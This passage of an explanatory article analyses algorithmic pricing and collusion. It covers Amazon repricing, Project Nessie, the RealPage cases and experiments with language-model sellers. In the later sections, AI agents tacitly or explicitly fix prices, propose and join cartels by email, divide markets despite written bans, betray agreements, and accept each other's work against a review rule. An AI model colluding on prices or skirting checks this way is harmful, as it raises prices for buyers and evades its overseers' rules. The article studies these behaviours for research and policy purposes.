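A pricing rule is also a commitment, because it keeps running unchanged until somebody edits it. Suppose both shops in the example install the rule "2 plus half the rival's price". The only pair of prices that satisfies both rules is 4 and 4, which earns each shop 24. A shop facing this rule sells 12 − 1.5p units, so its best price is exactly 4, and neither owner can gain by installing something else. If both rules add a fraction b of the rival's price to a suitable constant, the equilibrium price is

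10 / (3 − b).

This price rises from 3.33 when b is 0 towards 5, the joint-monopoly price, as b approaches 1. A price cut earns little when the rival's program automatically follows it most of the way down. The rule has no memory and no period of punishment, though one could still call this automatic response a threat. Brown and MacKay show that simple linear rules of this kind can support even the fully collusive price. They also show that the competitive price cannot be an equilibrium once any seller's rule depends on a rival's price.

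Prices set by rules like these converge only if the two fractions multiply to less than one. With a half on each side, any disturbance shrinks to a quarter of its size each time both programs have responded. The two sellers of the fly textbook used rules with no constant, and their multipliers had a product greater than one, so the prices kept rising. Against a rival that charged 0.9983 times its price, any markup above 0.17% would have sent both prices up without limit, and any smaller markup would have sent them towards zero. As Brown and MacKay remark, this was not an equilibrium. Either owner could have done better with a different rule, or just by setting a maximum price.

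### Price wars and resets on Amazon

The slow seller in these examples keeps most of its customers when its rival is slightly cheaper, but on Amazon's marketplace it would often lose them. Several merchants sell the same item on one page, and most purchases go through the Buy Box, the panel with the purchase button, which Amazon usually gives to one of the cheapest offers. A fast seller can then take most of the buyers by undercutting a slow one by a cent, so the slow seller has little to gain from setting a high price first.

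In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff measured how repricing software affects actual e-commerce prices. Firms that started using it cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. This is good for buyers, but undercutting works best against sellers who rarely update their prices. When two undercutting programs compete, they drive the price down to cost.

Repricing companies responded with "resetting" rules, which regularly raise the price so that competitors might follow. Suppose two sellers, Ann and Bob, take turns repricing a product in whole dollars. The product costs nothing to supply, and each turn 20 − p people buy it from the cheaper seller, where p is the lower price. A monopolist would charge $10 and earn $100 per turn. Ann's program always undercuts Bob's price by $1. Bob's program does the same to Ann's until undercutting would bring its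 price down to $4, and then it resets to $16.

1. Bob's program resets to $16. Ann's price is still $5, so she serves everyone for that turn.
2. Ann's program moves to $15, because its rule is to be $1 below Bob.
3. Bob's goes to $14, Ann's to $13, and so on down.
4. Ann's reaches $5. Bob's next step would be $4, so his program resets to $16 and the cycle starts again.

Over a twelve-turn cycle, Ann earns an average of about $50 a turn and Bob about $38, which together is 89% of the monopoly profit. The price averages exactly $10 as it falls from $15 to $5. Bob loses sales whenever he resets his price, but he earns far more than he would in a price war. Ann doesn't have to intend to cooperate, because the rule she installed to undercut Bob also raises her price after he raises his. Many merchants reset their prices after midnight, when a high price loses few sales.

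Resetting also works in practice. Musolff found that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, it eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. A 9.67% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would return a price to about where it began. The comparison is rough because the two figures are averages over different sets of products, but it suggests that resets have so far mostly reversed the price cuts from the price wars.

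Musolff's model predicts a worse outcome in the long run, with the average price over the cycle equal to the monopoly price. Both cycling and prices could rise significantly if the available software stays as it is. When the data were collected, cycling was still relatively rare, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

The rise is limited partly because a cycle needs one undercutter and one resetter. Two undercutters end up pricing at cost, and so do two resetters in the model, because neither rule can punish a rival that prices below the intended cycle. Choosing a rule is thus another Battle of the Sexes, in which the sellers need different rules and each would rather be the undercutter. If sellers earned Ann and Bob's profits in a cycle and nothing in a price war, and chose their rules independently, they would choose undercutting 57% of the time, and only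 about half of all pairs would form a cycle.

### Project Nessie

Raising a price first is profitable only if the others follow. In the example with the weekly shop, the follower raised its price by a quarter of the leader's increase, and the leader gained just 0.1 by leading. If the follower matched every price, the leader would sell 10 − p units at price p, so it would charge 5 and earn 25. A seller could therefore profit a good deal from knowing which rivals would follow its price.

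The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon built a program to find this out. Its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2023), describes a secret algorithm called Project Nessie that identified products for which Amazon predicted that "other online stores will follow Amazon's price increases". A report on thevergetoday.pages.dev, *Amazon project nessie algorithm ftc antitrust case* (2023), adds that the program allegedly checked whether retailers such as Target followed, and restored the old price if they did not. That would have limited Amazon's losses from a wrong guess. The FTC says the program took more than $1 billion from American households. WRAL TechWire reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon estimated that Nessie added $334 million to its profits in 2018. Amazon reportedly stopped using the program in 2019, though the FTC alleges that it has repeatedly considered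 turning it back on.

According to GeekWire, Amazon vehemently disputes that Nessie was a scheme to raise prices, and its general counsel, David Zapolsky, called the lawsuit "wrong on the facts and the law". No court has yet ruled on the allegation. A judge in Seattle is due to try the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing*. Both sides filed their last major pretrial answers on 25 November 2026, and replies are due on 23 December. The trial date could still move because Amazon and the FTC disagree over whether to keep it, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

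If the allegation is true, Nessie was a deployed leader in a leader-follower game, and the retailers that followed may have just been running ordinary price-matching software. It would also mean that a leader can have fast software, as long as it holds the higher price long enough for others to respond.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high without sellers threatening to punish undercutting and without any seller failing to maximise its profit. Economists have usually held that one or the other was necessary. In the paper's model, one seller installs a learning program and a second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

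The first seller's program is a no-regret learner. Its regret after T rounds is

(profit from the best single price, chosen in hindsight) − (profit actually earned).

A program is a no-regret learner if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, whatever the rival does. For example, if charging $5 every day for 1,000 days would have earned $10,000 and the program earned $9,900, its regret is $100, or 10 cents a day. Many standard learning methods have this property, and it seems a sensible requirement for pricing software.

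Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to $1 and takes the cheaper offer. The competitive price is then close to zero. If the second seller always charged $1, the learner would discover that it could win every sale at 99 cents. If the second seller kept undercutting, the learner would lower its price too.

The second seller does much better by drawing its price at random in every round, so that the chance of a price above x is 0.37/x for any x between $0.37 and $1. Its price is above 50 cents in 74% of rounds and exactly $1 in 37%. The learner then averages about 37 cents whatever it charges in that range. For example, 0.50 × 0.74 and 0.99 × 0.37 are both about 0.37. If the second seller makes high prices very slightly more likely, the learner settles just below $1. The learner then makes the sale whenever the second seller draws $1, and the second seller makes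 all the other sales. The second seller also averages 37 cents, so the buyer pays 74 cents on average.

The second seller's prices don't depend on what the learner does, so they cannot serve as a threat. The learner could not earn more by switching to any fixed price. The second seller arrived later but is the price leader, because the learner adapts to it. The theorem holds for any no-regret learner and any second-seller policy that earns at least as much as random pricing.

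Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however close to zero the competitive price is, so "near-monopoly" is a generous description of their result. The fractions in their proofs are small, though their numerical results suggest a fraction at least as high as the 74% in the example. They also assume that there are only two sellers, that the buyer always buys, and that each seller can see the odds with which the other picks its prices, whereas real sellers see only the prices.

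Prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use a stricter type of program, a no-swap-regret learner, which also could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. But if only one seller uses such a program, high prices can be a Nash equilibrium, so a regulator relying on this safeguard would have to require it of both.

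## Rivals that use the same pricing software or the same model

So far each seller has run its own pricing program, but many firms buy one from a vendor that also serves their rivals. In the leader-follower pricing example, the two shops each earn 22.2 at the competitive price of 3.33. If one vendor set both prices, it could charge the joint-monopoly price of 5 and earn each shop 25. Neither shop would have to threaten the other to keep the price high, because the vendor would make both decisions.

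The shops still have to decide whether to use the software. A shop that sets its own price does best by charging 3.75 if its rival stays at 5.

| | Rival uses the vendor | Rival prices alone |
|---|---|---|
| Use the vendor | 25.0, 25.0 | 18.8, 28.1 |
| Price alone | 28.1, 18.8 | 22.2, 22.2 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, except that the shops are choosing whether to subscribe instead of what price to set. The rivalry disappears only if something keeps both shops subscribed, such as an agreement, or other benefits of the software that exceed the 3.1 a shop gains by leaving.

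How worrying this is depends on what the rivals share. A vendor may pool their private data, or it may sell each of them the same pricing rule without passing information between them. Firms that don't share a vendor may still happen to run their pricing agents on the same language model.

### RealPage and apartment rents

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how RealPage's main product, AI Revenue Management, calculates the rents it recommends.

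1. The software collects applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the systems in which landlords run their buildings.
2. Models that RealPage trained on many landlords' private data predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit and how likely a current tenant is to renew.
3. The software uses these predictions to estimate supply and demand at one building, and recommends a rent for each floor plan.
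4. Rules called guardrails can override the result.

Property managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the software's recommendations, according to *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). Calder-Wang and Kim also point out that outsiders don't know whether the software uses demand at a single building or across the whole market. They estimate that a building loses about 3.3% of its tenants if it alone raises rent by 1%, while landlords lose only about 1.3% if every building does. Software that used the market-wide figure would recommend much higher rents.

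In August 2024 the Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, and in January 2025 they added six property managers as defendants. The plaintiffs alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage's software and to use it to align their pricing. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. Each landlord had signed a contract only with RealPage, but the government said they all knew the design's purpose. It also alleged that the guardrails tended to push rents up, and that competing landlords discussed pricing strategy at RealPage's user meetings.

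Pooled data would help a cartel even if the software only forecast demand. A landlord can normally hide a discount from its rivals, which makes undercutting hard to punish, but a vendor that receives every signed lease can see the discount.

### Better forecasts or higher margins

RealPage's defenders answer that better forecasting also moves prices. A landlord who notices a fall in demand early will cut rents sooner and fill the building, and one who notices a recovery early will raise rents sooner. In a boom, better forecasting and collusion would both lead to higher rents and more empty units, so rising rents in a growing city are weak evidence of collusion.

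Calder-Wang and Kim tested this with data on more than 37,000 buildings from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software had lower rents and higher occupancy than comparable buildings that didn't. Collusion would not explain this, so the forecasting defence is at least partly right.

In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged more and had lower occupancy. If the software only improved forecasting, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more landlords adopt it. Higher local costs could also raise rents and lower occupancy, so the researchers estimated renters' demand in ten cities and tested whether rents better fitted joint or individual profit maximisation. Among users of the same software, joint profit maximisation fitted better. The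 researchers found no significant sign of coordination between users of RealPage's YieldStar and users of LRO, a competing product until RealPage bought it in 2017. If landlords had simply learned to collude tacitly, the choice of software should not have mattered so much.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The paper, dated 18 February 2026, estimates it at $25 per unit per month for 4.2 million units, but Calder-Wang and Kim's slides from six days later give $53. Those figures are 1.7% and 3.7% of the $1,431 average rent in their ten cities. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), a White House report, also tried to isolate the effect of coordination. Its estimate was $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

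An analysis in PYMNTS, which draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, gives a reason to expect coordination to have a small effect on rents. Apartment buildings are nearly full, so a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival. Neighbouring landlords therefore already compete less, and coordination raises rents less. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) stress in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooled information can also change rents when every landlord is still competing. They are developing a method to identify rents too high for any such information to explain.

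### How the cases ended, and what the law now forbids

RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement bars its software, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. It must let landlords reject recommendations, and any limit on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement on 18 May 2026.

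Competing landlords can therefore keep buying the same software, but the software can no longer combine their current private data. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could mostly continue business as usual. That advice seems too relaxed, given the other cases. North Carolina is still pursuing its own case, WSOC-TV reports, and in September a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had ended their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The landlord LivCor agreed in June to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

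Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. On 15 October 2026, a court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, together worth $359.9 million. Despite Strupp's headline, the case continues against other defendants, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* by Robins Kaplan, lawyers for the renters.

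These settlements leave the central legal question open. Federal law forbids agreements to restrain competition, but a high price alone is not an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in Gibson v. Cendyn, a case about Las Vegas hotels, that competitors do not break the law merely by separately licensing the same pricing software. Some states have gone further. New York passed a law in October 2025 against software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt its recommended price.

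### Harrington's test

If buying the same software is lawful but agreeing with rivals to buy it is not, a court needs a way to tell them apart. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, derives one from the vendor's incentives. In Harrington's model, the software is useful because it adjusts prices to changes in demand, which firms cannot do on their own. The vendor charges each firm the most it would pay, which is its profit with the software minus its profit without it.

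Suppose first that firms decide independently whether to adopt the software. Software that raises the average price helps its users, but it helps non-users more, because they can undercut. In the two-shop example, if one shop has software that always charges 5, its rival earns 25 by adopting the same software and 28.1 by going without it. So the vendor keeps the average price at the competitive level and earns its fee because the software responds better to demand.

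If the firms have agreed that either all or none of them will adopt the software, each compares having it with a market in which nobody has it. The same software is then worth 25 − 22.2 = 2.8, and the vendor does best by acting as a cartel manager. The vendor sets a higher price as more firms join, because fewer outsiders are left to undercut them. Harrington's formulas give these average prices for a market of many sellers with the same average demand as the two shops.

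| Share of firms using the software | Users' price, coordinated adoption | Non-users' price, coordinated adoption | Everyone's price, independent adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.58 | 3.35 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 3.90 | 3.41 | 3.33 |
| 75% | 4.35 | 3.54 | 3.33 |
| 100% | 5.00 | – | 3.33 |

The test is therefore whether the average price charged by firms that use the software rises with the share of firms using it. An authority needs to know which firms adopted the software and what they charged, and it can compare cities or follow one market over time.

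Harrington warns that the share of adopters may itself depend on costs. If high-cost firms adopt first, users' average price can fall as others join, even when there is an agreement. Software that learns poses a more basic problem. The program in the model responds only to demand, but one that also responds to rivals could learn to punish undercutting, and prices would then rise with adoption without any agreement. The German petrol stations give a positive result, which Harrington cites as a proof of concept, but tacit collusion would explain it equally well. Calder-Wang and Kim's finding about neighbourhoods points the same way as the test, subject to their caveat about costs. Harrington offers a positive result only as circumstantial evidence, to weigh alongside messages and contracts, and it can support little more than that.

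### The same rule without shared data

Competitors can follow the same pricing rule even when they use different vendors. The Sling's *How Algorithms on Amazon "Look to Raise Prices 24/7"* notes that rival repricing companies advertise much the same tactics to Amazon merchants, such as matching a competitor's price without undercutting it and then edging the price up. Amazon rotates the Buy Box among sellers with similar offers, so a merchant that matches a higher price still gets a turn and has less reason to undercut. The article's evidence is mostly the companies' own advertising, which doesn't show how prices actually changed.

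Whether identical pricing rules raise prices depends on how the rule performs against itself. Two shops that both charge "2 plus half the rival's price" end up at 4, above the competitive price, while two shops that both undercut by a cent end up at cost.

### Sellers that run on the same language model

The same is true of language models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues had used with two. With four, the competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller was the cheapest model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with its reasoning set to the minimum. Lee instructed the models to maximise long-run profit and showed them the last 20 rounds of prices and their own sales and profits, but did not let them communicate or give them the demand formula.

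Lee ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The table covers the last 50 periods of each run. Profit gain is on the same 0% to 100% scale as for the Q-learning programs. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
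| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Four copies of GPT earned less than competitive sellers would because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers left. Four of the Gemini runs failed in a similar way when their prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00.

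On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model, but the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive, with prices close to the competitive level. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports single runs in which mixing two agent designs also brought prices down near the competitive level. In Lee's markets, however, adding Gemini tended to raise profits, because it always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and stopped lowering its price after about 30 rounds. These differences between pairs are suggestive at best, since none remains significant once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

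Gemini gained less from the high prices than its partners did. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference was enough to give DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When there was one seller of each model, however, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. As in the leader-follower pricing game, the seller that held the price up earned less than the one that priced just below it.

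These high prices look less like a learned equilibrium than the Q-learning programs' prices do. After round 30, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five. Yet a seller that dropped to 1.50 while three rivals stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The models mostly didn't take this extra profit, but stronger models might.

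### How likeness helps or harms cooperation

If two players always make the same choice, only the outcomes in which they match can occur. In the first shoe example, the shops earn $30 each if both charge $56 and $20 each if both charge $54, so a vendor that picks one rule for both shops will choose $56. It is less clear what two copies of a model will do if they decide separately. If each believes that the other will match its choice with probability q, and treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, it expects 30q from the high price and 20q + 40(1 − q) from the low one. The high price is better when q is above 0.8. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. A copy that takes the other's choice as fixed will charge the low price, and the other copy will do the same.

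Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication in which the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, sharply reducing their total rewards. Anthropic doesn't report the payoffs or the number of runs, so it is hard to say how often this happens. A more varied group might have included some agents that kept cooperating and gave the rest a reason to cooperate again.

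Similarity between agents is most useful in pure coordination games, where copies can find the same convention without discussing it. In one of Anthropic's software projects, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of the code. Similarity is harmful when players need to do different things. In Chicken, two copies both yield or both hold unless something random makes them choose differently, and agents that all make the same request can overload a shared system. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and won't all run on one company's model.

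## Language-model sellers that match prices or form cartels

The four sellers in each of Lee's markets could see one another's prices but could not communicate. Other experiments also give language models an email account or a chat channel, which lets the sellers agree on a price explicitly, as members of a cartel do. No court would enforce the agreement, so each seller can still break it.

### What an unenforceable promise can change

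In a single round of the shoe game, such a promise should change nothing, because the shop that made it still earns more by breaking it. The shop would also make the same promise whether or not it meant to keep it, so the rival learns nothing from it.

A promise can matter if the game repeats. With a discount factor δ of 0.6, a shop whose rival plays grim trigger does better by playing it too, so once the rival believes a promise to play it, the shop does better by keeping that promise. The rival still has some reason to doubt it, because a shop that planned to charge $54 all along would average $28 a round if the rival trusted it and $20 if not. At a δ of 0.9, that deception raises the average only from $20 to $22, so the promise is easier to believe.

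Sellers can also use messages to agree on which of many possible high prices to charge. A seller that cannot send messages has to raise its price first and loses sales while it waits for the others to follow.

### Two models that see only prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the two-seller logit market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. In each of 300 periods, each copy read both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with its notes from the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and chose a price. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion, give the demand formula or reveal that the rival was also a program.

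The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first ended by repeating that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second included the statement that a seller who charges less than its competitor will typically sell more. A regulator would find nothing to object to in either version. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but were much higher with the first, where the two sellers' combined profit was close to the joint-monopoly level. Agents given the first version also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so the second version added only emphasis.

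If sellers change prices every ten minutes, 300 periods take about two days, whereas the Q-learning programs would take 16 years to settle. The objection that programs learn too slowly to collude therefore does not apply to language models.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences (0.3%) mentioned one, nearly always as something to avoid. The researchers then went back to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent set a substantially higher price. Such sentences therefore raise prices, but they are so rare that they can hardly be the whole explanation. The sellers also seemed to reward and punish each other through their prices. When one cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over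 several periods.

GPT-4 is a very old model now, but the researchers found that their results also held with GPT-5.2.

### More sellers, and sellers that differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran the same kind of market with two to five copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model. They told each copy to use a discount factor of 0.95 and ran each market ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The competitive price, joint-monopoly price and critical discount factor in the table follow from the logit formula.

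| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | Critical discount factor | Price charged | Rounds until settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.39 | 1.80 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 1.63 | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.62 | 1.51 | Never |

The round counts include the 100 rounds of stable prices, so two sellers' prices converged in only about 95 rounds. Three sellers took slightly longer and reached the full joint-monopoly price.

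With five sellers, prices never settled, but they were about 15% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues reported only 3% because they compared every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price for five is 1.31. With four sellers, the same correction raises the figure from 11% to 23%.

The critical discount factors are all far below 0.95, so sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could in theory sustain the joint-monopoly price in all of these markets. This suggests that the larger groups had more trouble finding a common price than keeping themselves from undercutting it.

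Differences between two sellers mattered as well. Two copies told to care only about the current round charged 1.47, as theory predicts, while one patient and one impatient copy settled at 1.62. When the researchers hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient copies, the average fell from 1.80 to 1.58. Their model explains why. If a rival notices undercutting only with probability ρ, cooperation requires

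δ ≥ (T − R) / [(T − R) + ρ(R − P)].

For the shoe shops, the required δ is 0.5 if the rival always notices, 0.67 if it notices half the time and 0.91 if it notices one time in ten. A difference in model size mattered much less. A copy paired with a smaller version of the same model took longer to settle, but the average price was still 1.78.

The researchers repeated some of these tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five times each. Two patient copies charged 2.31, well above the joint-monopoly price, and two impatient ones charged 1.05, barely above the cost of 1. Neither price maximises anyone's profit, so the model seems to have gone further than its instructions implied. When the researchers told two patient copies to avoid collusion, the price dropped to 1.04. A seller's owner can therefore end high prices by adding one sentence to the instructions, but has little reason to do so.

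Owners may also let another model write the instructions. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, used a language model to rewrite sellers' instructions three times, based on records of simulated two-seller markets. Total profit hardly changed, because the sellers were already pricing above the competitive level. But prices became steadier, each seller's profit moved closer to its share of the monopoly profit, and the improvement carried over to markets outside those records. The rewritten instructions advised sellers to keep a stable discount relative to each other and to avoid ties. Both sellers received the same instructions, so the experiment is more like two firms sharing a vendor than two firms improving their instructions separately.

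### Dividing the market

Sellers with several products can collude without agreeing on any price, by dividing the products between them. Economists usually study this in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms can both make two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 12 minus the number of units on sale. If both firms sell both products, each firm makes 4 units of each product and earns 32 in total. If each firm takes one product, it makes 6 units and earns 36. A firm that also sells 3 units of the other's product earns 45 that round. This is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a critical discount factor of (45 − 36) / (45 − 32), or 0.69.

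In 2024, Lin and co-authors found that language-model firms divided markets between them without being told to and without exchanging messages. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues repeated the experiment with six pairings of models, running each of three regimes 90 times. With no rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the instructions did not reliably reduce collusion. Under the third regime, a separate program monitored the market for signs of coordination and imposed penalties announced to the firms in advance, and severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

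Unlike the ban, the penalties changed the payoffs. In the example above, an expected fine of more than 4 a round would make dividing the market less profitable than competing. A similar ban did work on GPT-5-mini in the pricing market, so how well a ban works without penalties seems to depend on the model and the game.

### What happens when a colluder is replaced

An owner or regulator who discovers collusion could try replacing one of the agents or removing the reward that led to it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both remedies, mainly in a game that doesn't involve prices. Two agents check computer code and then judge each other's work. The rules let an agent accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, but the log is always too long for the messages they can send. Each agent earns points for judging the other's work correctly, and accepting usually earns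 them, so pairs soon start to accept work based on a summary. Cahyono saved each pair's history after it had done this twice, then continued from that point under different conditions.

When Cahyono stopped the reward and told the agents so, pairs of GPT-6-Luna still accepted each other's work in 56% of episodes, compared with 100% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Pairs that had never received a reward never did this. When a new agent replaced one of the pair and there was no reward, the new agent always followed the rule, but the old one often kept breaking it. If the reward continued, the habit usually returned. With GPT-6-Luna, it returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the habit every time.

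These agents were working around a rule they could not satisfy, and Cahyono says the behaviour began as a reasonable adaptation. It is a weaker case of collusion than a price agreement, which harms buyers from the start.

A small pricing pilot gave a different result. Cahyono ran Fish and colleagues' market five times with GPT-6-Luna and counted the sellers as colluding once both had twice charged prices in a band around the joint-monopoly level. This happened in three markets. Over the next ten periods in each of those markets, both prices were in the band in all 30 periods when the same sellers continued, in 9 when a fresh copy replaced one seller, and in 1 when fresh copies replaced both.

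So replacement ended most of the collusion by this measure, but it did not help buyers. The fresh copies opened at even higher prices, near the maximum mentioned in their instructions. The two markets that never counted as collusive had also stayed above the joint-monopoly price. Three markets are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that a model with no history doesn't necessarily start by competing.

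### Sellers that can talk

A chat channel should help larger groups if their main trouble is finding a common price. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where they all bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

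The temptation to cheat grows quickly with the number of sellers in a game like this. If n sellers offer identical goods and share the monopoly profit equally, a seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes nearly the whole profit for a round. The critical discount factor, the minimum patience needed to sustain the high price, is 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. Eight sellers can therefore sustain a high price if they are patient enough, and they can use messages to agree on it instead of searching for it. The contrast with the five silent sellers in Keppo and colleagues' market is suggestive, but both the models and the markets differed.

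Anthropic also removed every direct channel between the agents and found that they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but the matching prices would also need to be high, because sellers of identical goods charge identical prices even when they compete as hard as they can.

Sellers in other simulations have been just as open. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* quotes a seller that asked a rival to stay one dollar above its own price so that it could make the sale, and offered to swap places with the rival in the next batch. Such rotation is familiar from human bidding cartels. Another seller, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, called for a high price floor "from the start".

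### Truces in Vending-Bench Arena

The longest record of language-model sellers making and breaking promises comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena simulation, each model runs a vending machine at the same location for a year. The models choose their stock, negotiate with suppliers and set their own prices, and they can email one another. The table lists the models in four rounds of games in 2026.

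| Month | Models | Proposed a price agreement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | The other three |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 | Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None | – |

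In February, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that its successor, Opus 4.8, still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* later reported that Fable 5 was the only model to propose collusion across five runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 went ahead with its plan even though it wrote in its reasoning that the plan was "technically collusion, which is risky".

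The July games included the clearest case of betrayal. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

If the drinks are identical and every buyer takes the cheapest, a seller that undercuts the others by a cent raises its profit from about 22 cents per buyer (a third of the sales at $2.15) to 64 cents (all of the sales at $2.14). The agreement also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the exact price it had to beat. Theory predicts that a seller will undercut in a one-round game, but these sellers would meet again the next day, and the others could retaliate.

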